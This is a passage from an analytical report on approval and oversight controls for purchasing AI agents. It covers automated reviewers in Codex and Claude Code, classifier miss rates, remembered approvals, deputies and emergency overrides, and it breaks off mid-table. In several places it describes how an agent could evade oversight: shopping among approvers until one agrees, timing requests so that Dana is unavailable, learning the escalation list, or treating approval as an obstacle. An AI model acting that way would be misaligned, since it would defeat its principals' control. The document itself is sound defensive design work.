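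The policy can require a fixed sequence, such as a program officer, then an authorising official, then an inspector general. Earlier versions of the draft wrongly claimed to prove that the signatures had followed this sequence. Someone could prepare all the records beforehand, collect the signatures in reverse and present them in the expected order. The version of 6 September 2026 offers an option that requires each approver after the first to sign a fingerprint of the previous person's completed approval, so each signature depends on the one before it. This option has no formal proof yet, and it does not show that an approver read the earlier approval.

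Having spare approvers reduces delay but can weaken the check. Suppose each approver is reachable in time with probability 90% and misses 20% of bad orders, independently of the others. If the firm has two approvers and needs both, they can complete a decision 81% of the time, and both miss 4% of bad orders. If it needs any two of three, at least two are reachable 97.2% of the time. But if all three answer and a refusal counts only as a missing approval, the share of bad orders that collect two approvals is

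3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

A rule that one refusal ends the request keeps the figure at 4% or below. Schrock lets the system that relies on the approvals treat a signed refusal as evidence against the action. The firm should therefore state in its policy whether one refusal ends the request. Otherwise an agent could respond to a refusal by asking the remaining approvers.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be. It also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU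 or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and police and border authorities are among the most likely users of remote identification systems.

Recital 73 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people who confirm a match, so they need not both be independent of the search. This resembles the combined rule for Dana's firm, in which the person who ran the search gives one confirmation and somebody else gives the other. Under the same recital, automatic log entries can serve as a record of the separate verifications. These entries can show that two people confirmed a match, but they may not show whether the second person looked at the faces before learning the first person's conclusion.

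### How much a second reviewer catches

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad order with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each reviewer misses 20% of bad orders, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second catches four out of five bad orders that the first let through, but only two out of five if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If both always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches none of these orders and only adds delay.

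The difference affects whether a second review is worth its cost. If one in a hundred $4,000 orders is bad and each bad order loses the whole amount, one reviewer leaves an average loss of $8 per order. A second, independent reviewer saves $6.40 of that, but only $3.20 if the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the reviewer's time costs $2 per order, as Dana's did, that leaves $4.40 or $1.20 to cover the cost of waiting. Requiring both reviewers to approve also blocks more good orders, nearly 10% if each reviewer wrongly refuses 5%.

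These figures assume that Dana is trying to catch bad orders. If she rigged the order herself, she won't stop it, and the colleague is the only protection. A colleague who misses 20% of such orders would still stop the other 80%, so the case for a second person is much stronger where the firm fears fraud than where it fears mistakes.

Hospitals have the most direct evidence on mistakes, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it to a patient. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) reviewed the research in *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines* and found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. In the trial they report, errors fell by 29%, from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse to 2.12 with two. If each nurse missed 20% of errors, an independent second check would have reduced errors by 80%, and the formula gives a correlation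 of about 0.64 for a 29% reduction. The real miss rate is unknown, so this only indicates how far the result is from independence.

Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, had better results in a simulation. They planted errors and randomly assigned nurses to work with or without a second check. Of the nurses working alone, 9% noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% when a second nurse checked. For a vial with the wrong contents, detection rose from 54% to 100%. Both rates with a second check were higher than the 17% and 79%, approximately, expected from two nurses working independently. But the study had only 43 pairs, and its estimate for the dosage error was compatible with no effect. Nurses may also check more carefully in a simulation than on a busy ward.

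*Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) reports on 298 nurses observed giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The researchers compared what they saw with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses performed one for nearly all of these, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. Where policy required double-checking, the researchers found no significant association between the check and fewer errors.

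Where a second check was optional, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. One explanation is that people check more carefully when they have decided that a check is needed. But this part of the study can't establish cause, because the doses nurses chose to check may have differed in other ways from the rest. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average, so a firm that copied the usual hospital practice could pay for a lot of checking and get little benefit.

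The finding about primed checks affects how a firm should present an order to its second reviewer. For valuable actions with a fixed order of approvers, Schrock recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions. This makes it harder for a dishonest intermediary to tell each approver a different story, but it also primes the later approvers. Dana's colleague could instead receive the original order, check the supplier against a public company register and record a finding before seeing Dana's answer. If the two disagree, the software can show each of them the other's reasons.

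Adding reviewers can make each one less careful. Schrock warns that a group may spread responsibility so thinly that no member feels decisive. A firm can watch for this problem by measuring how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse.

Experiments on dishonesty are less reassuring than the table of correlations. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) used a standard corruption game in which participants acting as officials could take bribes. Schickora found that requiring two people to take a decision, known as the "four-eyes principle", increased corrupt behaviour. The officials decided together and could both profit, unlike a reviewer who checks someone else's request and gains nothing by approving it.

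*The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested how lying changes with who profits. One participant rolled a die in private and reported a number. A second participant saw the report, then rolled a die and reported a number too. Both earned money if the numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Honest pairs would have matched in about 17% of rounds, but participants reported matches in about 82%. They lied less when one player's pay did not depend on the result. The stakes were small and nobody faced dismissal or prosecution, so the rates do not transfer to a company, but the effect of shared profit probably does.

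Dana's firm should therefore choose reviewers whose pay and targets do not depend on her purchases. If her department earns a bonus for finishing a project early, a colleague there has a reason to approve whatever speeds it up. The firm could also pick a reviewer at random from other departments, much as Clark and Wilson suggested for the steps of a purchase, so that Dana cannot know in advance whom she would have to persuade.

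## Letting another agent decide

Adding a second reviewer takes time, and many firms already get more requests than their staff are willing to read. Several products therefore let software answer in the principal's place. A supervising agent may resolve requests from the agents below it, a separate reviewing agent may take over the user's role, or the software may reuse the answer to an earlier request. In each case an order can go out without Dana seeing it, so her control depends on what she agreed to in advance and on whether the software keeps to it.

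### A supervising agent answers for the agents below it

Overslash checks every call an agent makes to an outside service, and its *Permissions* describes two levels of control. Administrators set a ceiling by deciding which services a group of users may reach and whether they may read, write or delete there. Each agent inherits the ceiling of the user who owns it. Within that ceiling, the agent also needs a key, which is a permission for a particular action on a particular resource, such as placing orders with one supplier.

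If the purchasing agent tries to place the $1,800 order without the key for it, Overslash proceeds as follows:

1. The server compares the order with the ceiling. If the order exceeds it, the server refuses at once, and nobody can approve it.
2. Otherwise, the server holds the order and assigns it to the nearest agent above the purchasing agent that could grant the key, or to Dana if none could.
3. The supervising agent has one minute to answer before Dana receives a notification.
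4. If the supervising agent leaves the request unanswered for five minutes (the default), the server passes it to the next party up the chain.
5. When the supervising agent approves, the server checks that it stands above the purchasing agent in the chain and already holds the key it is granting.
6. The order must then go out within 15 minutes, or the approval lapses.

An agent may have only three requests pending, and a fourth pushes out the oldest. If the purchasing agent raised all four of Dana's orders before anyone answered, the first would drop out of the queue.

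The server enforces attenuation by comparing keys, without checking dollar amounts. A key has one slot for the resource, so a key that names the supplier has no obvious place for a price. A supervising agent that may order from a known supplier could therefore approve the $7,200 order as well as the $1,800 one. The ceiling doesn't limit the amount either, because even a $60,000 order counts as a "write". Dana's firm would have to enforce the amounts in its ordering system or define separate actions for small and large orders.

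The reservation for new suppliers works better. If each of the supervising agent's keys covers only one supplier, the agent has no key for the new supplier, and the $4,000 order goes to Dana. A single key covering all suppliers would remove this protection.

Overslash also lets any agent that holds a key approve the key's use by the agents below it, even if it has no separate right to pass authority on. Dana might not have chosen this rule.

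### A separate agent reviews in the user's place

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. To do anything outside the sandbox, it asks for approval. With Auto-review turned on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. The reviewer reads a condensed record of the session and the exact action, looks up missing facts if needed, and approves or refuses with reasons. After a refusal, Codex must find a materially safer way to continue or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end Codex's current turn.

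OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes letting an agent review Codex's requests in the user's place as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits stay the same, but each approval still adds an action to what Codex may do. In Overslash, a supervising agent gives such approvals from permissions it holds. The reviewing agent in Codex holds no such permissions and relies on authority the user delegated to it by changing a setting.

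A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewing agent, which may refuse again if the policy bars users from overruling that kind of refusal. This would suit limits the firm imposes on Dana but would be strange for limits she set herself.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that sessions at OpenAI stop for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 needed approval, and the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

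The comparison assumes that manual mode would have stopped for all 720 actions. Auto-review stopped 3 times, which gives a ratio of 240. With so few stops the ratio is unstable, since one more would have lowered it to 180. The ratio also depends on the sandbox. If the user had already permitted a few routine web addresses, manual mode would have produced fewer than 720 questions, and Auto-review would have eliminated fewer of them.

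The other headline figure, an approval rate of about 99%, comes from a sample of internal sessions in March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewing agent's answers with requests that users had approved, so the figure shows that the agent seldom blocks what users allow. It cannot show that the users' approvals were right, and a program that approved everything would score 100%.

Separate tests measured how many dangerous actions the reviewing agent stops. They used some synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

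| Test | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening security or deleting data | 90.3% |
| Text from outside redirects the agent, in three categories of attack | 99.3% |
| Harder monitoring benchmark, counting a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it | 96.1% |

These rates allow a rough estimate for the snapshot. If all seven refusals were correct and the reviewing agent catches 90.3% of bad requests, it missed about

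7 × 0.097 / 0.903 ≈ 0.75,

or less than one bad request in 10,000 actions. The estimate holds only if real bad requests are as easy to recognise as the test cases, and it leaves out the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed. OpenAI has also changed the reviewer since the tests. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime*, describes safer default settings for automatic review in a release of 5 August.

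### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic added a similar feature, auto mode, to its coding agent Claude Code in March 2026. The announcement describes it as a mode in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or the firm has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require asking the user. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.

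| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Those that need to leave the sandbox | Those that no rule settles, apart from most file reading and project edits |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their output | User's messages, project instructions and the agent's actions |
| After repeated refusals | Ends the turn | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
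| Questions that still go to the user | Permission to operate other applications | Actions under an "ask" rule and tools that require a person's answer |

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the classifier judges only what the agent did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that adding the explanations and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

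The classifier is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. This resembles the legal test for actual authority, which also starts from what the principal communicated. When the classifier allows an action because the user's words authorised it, it is interpreting consent the user has already given, whereas Dana's approval of a new supplier would be new consent.

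Interpreting consent is also where it fails most often. The classifier works in two stages: a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested them on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
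| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, it treated a user's request that Claude clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the branch's history. At Dana's firm, the same mistake would be to treat "order more printers" as consent to use a new supplier.

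Later results look better for the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a controlled study, while paid testers who saw the same commands blocked 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study compares the classifier with inattentive approval, not careful review.

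Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. People may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

Delegation between agents makes the classifier's job harder. When one copy of Claude directs another, it acts as the second copy's user, so whatever it asks for looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the second copy starts, while the classifier can still tell that an agent chose it. It also reviews the second copy's actions as they happen and its report at the end. If the firm attached a reviewer only to the purchasing agent, the supervising agent's instruction to try a new supplier would look to that reviewer like Dana's own wish.

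### Past answers settle new cases

Software can also reuse the principal's earlier decisions. UiPath's *Agent memory* describes a preview feature that does this. When a person resolves an escalation, the system stores the facts of the request, the person's comment and the outcome. Before the agent next raises the same kind of escalation, it searches these records. If the closest one is similar enough, the agent applies the old outcome and continues without asking anyone. Otherwise it asks a person and stores the new answer.

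A developer sets how similar the cases must be and how much each fact counts, with weights that add up to 100%. UiPath's *Configuring agent memory* recommends higher weights for facts that define the case, such as a customer number. The choice can decide whether Dana hears about an order. Suppose she has approved $4,000 of printers from one new supplier, and the purchasing agent now wants the same printers at the same price from another. If the system takes a weighted average, and the threshold is 0.80, two sets of weights give opposite results:

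| Fact | Similarity to the earlier order | Weights that favour the item | Weights that favour the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |
| Price | 1.0 | 30% | 10% |
| Supplier | 0.3 | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall similarity** | | **0.86** | **0.51** |

If the system uses the first set of weights, it approves the order under Dana's name with a supplier she has never considered, but if it uses the second, it refers the decision to her.

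Earlier, approving order x enlarged the purchasing agent's authority from A to A ∪ {x}. A remembered approval enlarges it to A ∪ N(x), where N(x) contains every future order that the system will treat like x. Overslash's "allow & remember" shows the resolver N(x) before they agree. In Overslash's example of an agent that sends e-mail, the resolver can apply the rule to one recipient or to anyone, for 24 hours or 30 days. In UiPath, N(x) depends on a similarity score, so nobody can list its members, but a developer can test sample cases before deploying the agent.

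Agents can also share a memory space. If a colleague with a higher limit approves a $7,200 order for his own agent, Dana's agent could receive the same answer to a similar request. As UiPath describes it, the stored item doesn't record whose authority the answer rested on. The system also retrieves only the best match, so it could use an old approval instead of a more recent refusal if the approval more closely resembles the new order.

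Stored permissions accumulate unless they expire or someone deletes them. If Dana chooses "remember" twice a month and the rules never expire, her agents hold 24 rules after a year. With a 30-day expiry, they hold about two at any time. UiPath's *Escalations and Agent Memory* (2025) describes a system in which answers expire after three months and the person resolving a request can choose not to store the answer. UiPath's current manual mentions neither feature, but it does mention that administrators can disable or delete stored answers.

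A rule can also apply to agents other than the one that prompted it. If the purchasing agent inherits its permissions from the supervising agent, Overslash stores the new rule with the supervising agent, and all the agents below it can use the rule. Agents acquire keys only through remembered approvals, so each such approval can also widen what a supervising agent may approve for others.

### The gain in time and the loss of oversight

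Sending every escalated order to Dana added an estimated 72 hours of waiting per week for orders that the supervising agent could have approved. Almost all of that waiting would disappear if the supervising agent answered for her. Programmers get far more questions than a buyer does, and an agent that has to wait for each answer cannot work through the night.

Some of this volume comes from poorly set limits. OpenAI advises users to permit common safe work inside the sandbox before asking a reviewing agent to handle the rest. Raising the purchasing agent's limit to $2,000 would serve the same purpose for Dana.

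A stronger argument is that people who are asked too many questions turn the protection off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had permitted every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything on a computer. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, even perfect human review of the other 75% of sessions would stop only 75% of those actions. An automatic reviewer that ran in every session and missed 17% of them would stop 83%. The advantage shrinks if people skip the checks mainly in isolated test environments, where mistakes do little damage.

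Dana has less reason to accept this trade-off, because she gets perhaps 30 requests a week and can read them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

She would also stop seeing her agents' requests. If the supervising agent answers within a minute, she receives no notice, cannot object, and does not learn that the purchasing agent has asked about the same odd supplier five times. A weekly list of approvals would show her the pattern, but only after the orders had gone out.

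The reviewer may also repeat the agent's mistake. A model that reads too much into an instruction to "clean up" when acting may do so again when reviewing. In Codex, the reviewer is itself a Codex agent. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on a fixed model, but Anthropic may substitute the agent's own model if the fixed one is unavailable.

No published figure gives the correlation between the agent's errors and the reviewer's. In Anthropic's tests, the full classifier missed 17% of the overreaching actions that agents had actually attempted, but only 5.7% of the synthetic leaks. This difference would be consistent with the reviewer sharing the agent's blind spots, but the two sets contain different kinds of action and one is very small.

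A supervising agent is even less independent. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. The supervising agent delegated the purchasing agent's job as part of its own, so it is under the same pressure to get the order through. A reviewing agent with no task to complete is a better choice for orders where the firm fears overreach, though the supervising agent can better supply facts about what the job requires.

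### Conditions for handing over the resolver role

Dana can let software approve orders without giving up her authority, provided that the software acts on a grant from her and stays inside it. In the resolver check, the requirement that the answer come from the principal would give way to this test for a machine:

```
grant = current grant of the resolver role to sender

may_approve = grant exists
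              and grant is neither revoked nor expired
              and order in grant.scope
              and order in authority(grant.giver)
              and order not in reserved
```

If a supervising agent approves the order on its own authority, the order must also fall within that authority. A grant such as "approve orders up to $3,000 from known suppliers until 31 December" would cover the $1,800 order but none of the other three.

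An agent may resolve escalated decisions only if someone who holds that authority deliberately grants it. Codex comes close to meeting this condition. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex sends requests to the user by default and that the user must select the reviewing agent. Since August 2026, the user can do this with a single option at startup (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*), which makes it easy to hand over the role without considering which decisions go with it.

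Anthropic has moved further from requiring users to grant this authority explicitly. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. A notice tells users of the change, and people who had chosen another mode keep it unless they agree to switch. Anyone else who overlooks the notice appoints a reviewer without deciding to. But Anthropic ignores an instruction to start auto mode if it comes from a project's own settings files, so whoever supplies the code cannot appoint the reviewer.

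Revocation has to take effect at once, including for requests already under review. When a user leaves auto mode while the classifier is reviewing an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have required one, and asks the user instead. Overslash rechecks the permission for self-approval on every call. A firm that uses stored answers also has to delete or disable them, because switching off the reviewing agent leaves them in force.

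The ceiling must be one that neither the reviewer nor the people it serves can override. Overslash's group ceiling meets this condition for access to services, but not for amounts of money. Anthropic's Claude Code has "hard" rules, which no consent can lift, and "soft" rules, which a clear instruction from the user can override. A developer's personal exception can also override an organisation-wide soft rule. A firm that wants a true ceiling should therefore use a hard rule or, for actions that must never happen, a central rule that blocks them before they reach the classifier.

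Decisions reserved for a person have to bypass the automated decision-maker. Claude Code's "ask" rules do this by sending the user a question before the classifier runs. But the rules match a command's wording, so the same operation written differently may not trigger the question. Reserving decisions by their effect, such as "any payment to a supplier not on the list", is safer if the payment system can enforce it.

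A reservation that exists only in conversation is even weaker. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier enforces it by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Dana's exception for new suppliers could be lost the same way if she had only mentioned it in a chat with the supervising agent.

Finally, the record must show that a machine gave the approval and on whose behalf. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes one field that marks the actor as an AI agent and another that names the person who initiated the event. Overslash's *Audit* gives the full chain, such as the agent "henry" under the user "alice". Not every system records this yet. Until May 2026, programs that audit Agno's agents could not see who had resolved an approval, according to Agno's *Read the full resolved-approval record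 in post-hooks* (2026).

When an order passes under a remembered approval, its log entry needs to include the number of the stored rule. Overslash records the creation of the rule and each order sent under it, but makes no new approval entry for those orders because nobody approved them at the time. The rule's number would let an auditor trace an order back to the answer Dana gave months earlier and see whether she had meant to include that supplier.

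## When the principal does not answer

Software can handle routine approvals, but some orders can be approved only by Dana, and she will not always be available. Suppose she boards an eight-hour flight at noon with two escalated orders waiting. One is for the $7,200 of printers, which the firm can do without for a week, and the other is for an $1,800 part for a machine that has stopped. The control component could refuse both orders when their deadlines pass, hold them until she lands, pass them to a deputy (a person named in advance to answer when she cannot), or let someone at the firm override the hold in an emergency.

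### Refusing and waiting

A fail-closed design treats silence as a refusal. Sill works this way for every held order. Once a minute, a program checks for requests past their deadline and closes them, and no setting turns a timeout into an approval. If the merchant's staff are all away, the merchant loses a sale, but nobody's card is charged by default.

Sill signs the same type of record for a timeout as for a rejection by a person, except that the resolver field contains "timeout_cron" instead of the person's name. A firm that counts refusals to judge whether its agents make sensible requests should separate the two, since a timeout is no evidence of whether the order was sensible.

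AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists holding a request open with no deadline as an anti-pattern because the agent can stall indefinitely. AWS recommends a timeout that leads to secondary reviewers, management or a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. A waiting request can also be refused by accident. Overslash limits pending requests to three, so a fourth during Dana's flight would remove the first before she had seen it.

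The deadline should depend on the order. The printers could wait until the next evening with little loss, but the part needs an answer within the hour.

### An ordered list of people

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism passes an unanswered request along a list that the firm has set up beforehand:

1. The component sends the request to the first person and starts that person's clock. The firm sets the time limit, which must be at least 60 seconds.
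2. If delivery fails, the component moves to the next person at once.
3. Anyone on the list may ask for more time once, up to the length of the original limit.
4. If the limit passes without a decision, the component notifies the next person within 30 seconds.
5. If everyone's time runs out, the component either suspends the record or ends the agent's session and revokes its mandate.

The last step defaults to suspension, which differs from Sill's refusal. The request stays pending and the record locked until someone resolves the matter by hand.

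The firm must choose these outcomes in advance, so nobody can pick a convenient one after learning who is away. It may also choose automatic approval when one person's time runs out, but the component must check the firm's policy first. The component may never approve automatically if the firm has classed the action as high-value or if a policy sent the request to a human. A policy sends Dana the orders from new suppliers, so the component could not automatically approve one if she didn't answer.

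Suppose three people have 30 minutes each, and each answers in time with probability 0.7. If their availability is independent, the share of requests that nobody answers is

(1 − 0.7)³ = 0.027,

or 2.7%, after a wait of 90 minutes. The first person answers 70% of requests, the second 21% and the third 6.3%. At 30 requests a week, slightly fewer than one would go unanswered.

But colleagues are often unreachable at the same time because of a public holiday, a company meeting or a network failure. Suppose such an event makes all three unreachable 10% of the time, while each still answers 70% of requests overall. The share of requests that nobody answers rises to about 11%, four times what it would be if their absences were independent. Adding a fourth person in the same office would help much less than replacing one of the three with someone in another city.

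The firm could ask all three at once, which would cut the longest wait to 30 minutes with the same 2.7% unanswered. But if all three were equally quick, Dana would decide only about a third of the requests, compared with 70% under an ordered list that starts with her. She also seems able to decide after her half hour has passed, because Sato's component accepts a decision from anyone on the list while the request is pending.

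In Overslash, an unanswered request moves up the chain after five minutes by default, and the chain ends with the user. The rule therefore helps when an agent is absent, but not when Dana is. An administrator could still resolve the request, but that right comes from running the software, so the firm should check that any administrator who resolves requests this way also has authority to spend the money.

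### Appointing a deputy

Being on the list does not give anyone authority over Dana's orders. Under attenuation, a deputy's authority must come from Dana or from someone above her. If the firm adds its IT manager because he always answers his phone, his approval carries no more authority than the supervising agent's.

Dana should appoint her deputy before any request arrives, for stated actions and a stated time. Her appointment for the flight might read:

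```
deputy:        the warehouse manager
appointed by:  Dana
actions:       orders to known suppliers,
               up to $8,000 each and $15,000 in total
period:        7 October, 12:00, to 8 October, 09:00
condition:     Dana has not answered within 30 minutes
further deputies: none
```

The warehouse manager could then approve both the part and the printers. The $4,000 order to a new supplier would still wait for Dana, because she did not include it in the appointment. She could have included it, since she reserved that decision herself, but software should never treat a general appointment as covering reserved decisions. The $60,000 order would go to the person above her as before, because she can't appoint anyone to do what she may not do herself.

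The end date is there because people forget to cancel a deputy's appointment, and someone appointed for a summer holiday may still be able to approve orders in winter. The total prevents a large purchase from being approved as several small ones. The last line follows the rule in agency law that a human agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent.

If the agent chooses the deputy, it can look for someone who will say yes. Suppose five colleagues would each approve a particular bad order with probability 20%, independently of one another. An agent that may ask any one of them gets the order approved 20% of the time. If it may keep asking until someone agrees, the figure is

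1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

An agent optimised to finish tasks may learn which colleague answers quickly and approves, even if it intends no harm. A human requester has the same incentive to seek out that colleague. If the warehouse manager wants an order, he should not be the deputy who approves it or choose who does.

An agent can also influence who answers by choosing when to ask. If it asks at two in the morning, whoever is on call will usually answer instead of Dana. Sato's ban on showing the agent the list makes this harder, but the draft also defines a status query that returns which people the component has notified. If agents may use that query, they could learn the list over time. A firm can check its log for this problem by comparing what the deputy approves with what Dana approves, and it can hold non-urgent requests until she returns.

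If an order needs both Dana's consent and an independent person's agreement, the deputy may give the consent but should not also act as the independent person. Otherwise, Dana's absence would reduce two checks to one. The log should record the answer as "approved by the warehouse manager, as deputy for Dana", with the appointment number.

### A mandate that ends during the wait

The longer a request waits for an answer, the more likely it is that the authority behind it will have ended. If Dana's superior revokes the purchasing agent's mandate while Dana is in the air, the component should close the requests pending under that mandate, and any later approval should have no effect. The deputy may not have heard about the revocation, so the component has to check the mandate when the answer arrives and again when the order goes out.

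Not every system rechecks the mandate when an order is approved. Sill verifies the buyer's mandate before it holds an order, and its documented approval steps rely on that result without checking whether the mandate is still in force. If Dana's firm revokes the mandate at 2:15 and the merchant approves the order at 2:45, the firm may still be charged and would have to cancel with the merchant directly.

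Expiry is less clear-cut than revocation, because nobody has decided that the purchase should stop. Suppose the mandate expires at midnight, and at 12:20 a.m. Dana approves a request made that evening. She still has authority to place the order, so the firm could treat her answer as a new mandate for that one purchase. A deputy appointed only to answer requests under the old mandate could not grant a new one. It is simpler to set each request's deadline no later than the mandate's expiry and show that deadline to whoever has to answer. The deputy's own appointment must also be valid when the deputy answers, not just when the request arrives.

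If the firm cancels the project behind a pending request, Sato's component ends the agent's session and revokes the agent's mandate. It does the same even if the firm suspends the project for a day, so Dana would have to issue a new mandate when work resumed.

Authority can also end after an approval but before the work is finished. When an approval has a time limit, Sato lets an action finish if it began before the limit, but the approval no longer covers an action that has not begun. A firm could apply the same rule to revocation and treat an order as begun once it goes to the supplier. Revoking the approval after that would mean cancelling the order, which depends on the supplier's terms.

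### Emergency access

Sometimes nobody on the list can be reached, or no appointment covers the problem. Hospitals have long faced this with patient records, and many let staff override the normal restrictions in an emergency. Researchers call this "break-glass" access, after the glass in front of a fire alarm. *How to securely break into RBAC* (2009) points out that ordinary role-based access control can only grant or deny a request. Break-glass access lets the user override a denial in a controlled way and justify it. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes the purpose as preventing a system from stagnating when this could lead to deaths or other losses.

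*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes how a large hospital in Porto built such a system. Portuguese law restricts genetic information to specialists, and the hospital's ethics commission named 11 doctors who could open genetic reports freely. When anyone else tries, the software checks whether that user's profile allows an override, warns of the consequences and prompts for a reason. It records the attempt even if the user turns back. Each week, the user's superior receives a summary by e-mail and can ask for a justification or take disciplinary action.

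Later logs show how staff used it. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the authorised group between May 2009 and December 2012. Users went ahead in 55% of these attempts and gave up after the warning in 45%. The warning may have deterred fewer people than this suggests, because 93% of those who gave up closed the browser instead of pressing the button provided, and some may have mistaken the warning for an error and tried again.

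People outside the authorised group made 91% of all attempts, so the emergency route had become the normal one. Only 40% of those who went ahead selected urgency as their reason. Another 27% selected "I belong or should belong to the authorised group", including one user who did so 131 times. About half of those who wrote their own reason said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Many of these people probably had good reason to see the reports, which suggests that the list of authorised doctors was too short. Weekly summaries should have revealed this, but they only help if someone reads them and can change the rule.

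Other studies found similar habits. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) concluded from a hospital's logs that staff used the exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. The log's size and the uninformative reasons staff gave made it infeasible to audit for misuse. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on cabinets that dispense medicines, reports that nurses' frequent non-urgent overrides bypass the pharmacist's check. The review links the habit partly to queues at the cabinets and unclear rules, and one suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions on time.

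This evidence supports a narrow emergency route for Dana's firm. A few named people, such as shift managers, could release a held order that production is waiting for, but only up to a fixed amount and from known suppliers. Agents should not be able to use the route, because an agent under pressure to finish its task could treat every hold as an emergency. The software should alert Dana and her superior immediately each time the route is used, since a weekly e-mail would arrive after the supplier had shipped the goods. Within a few days, someone other than the person who used it should review whether the use was justified and whether the ordinary rules need to change. If shift managers use the route every week, the firm probably needs another deputy or a higher limit.

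The firm grants this authority in advance, so an order within its terms is authorised from the start. If a shift manager's order goes beyond those terms, the firm has to decide whether to ratify it.

### When refusal does more harm than acting

Refusing by default is sensible for most purchases because the firm can usually buy the same thing tomorrow. It does more harm than good when delay is expensive and a mistaken order is cheap. Let b be the share of bad orders among the requests that nobody answers, L the loss from a bad order, and H the harm from failing to place a good one in time. On average, placing the order is better than refusing it if (1 − b)H > bL, which is the same as

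b < H / (H + L).

With invented costs of delay, and assuming that the firm loses the full price of a bad order, the results are:

| Order | Harm from delay (H) | Loss if bad (L) | Acting is better if the share of bad orders is below |
|---|---|---|---|
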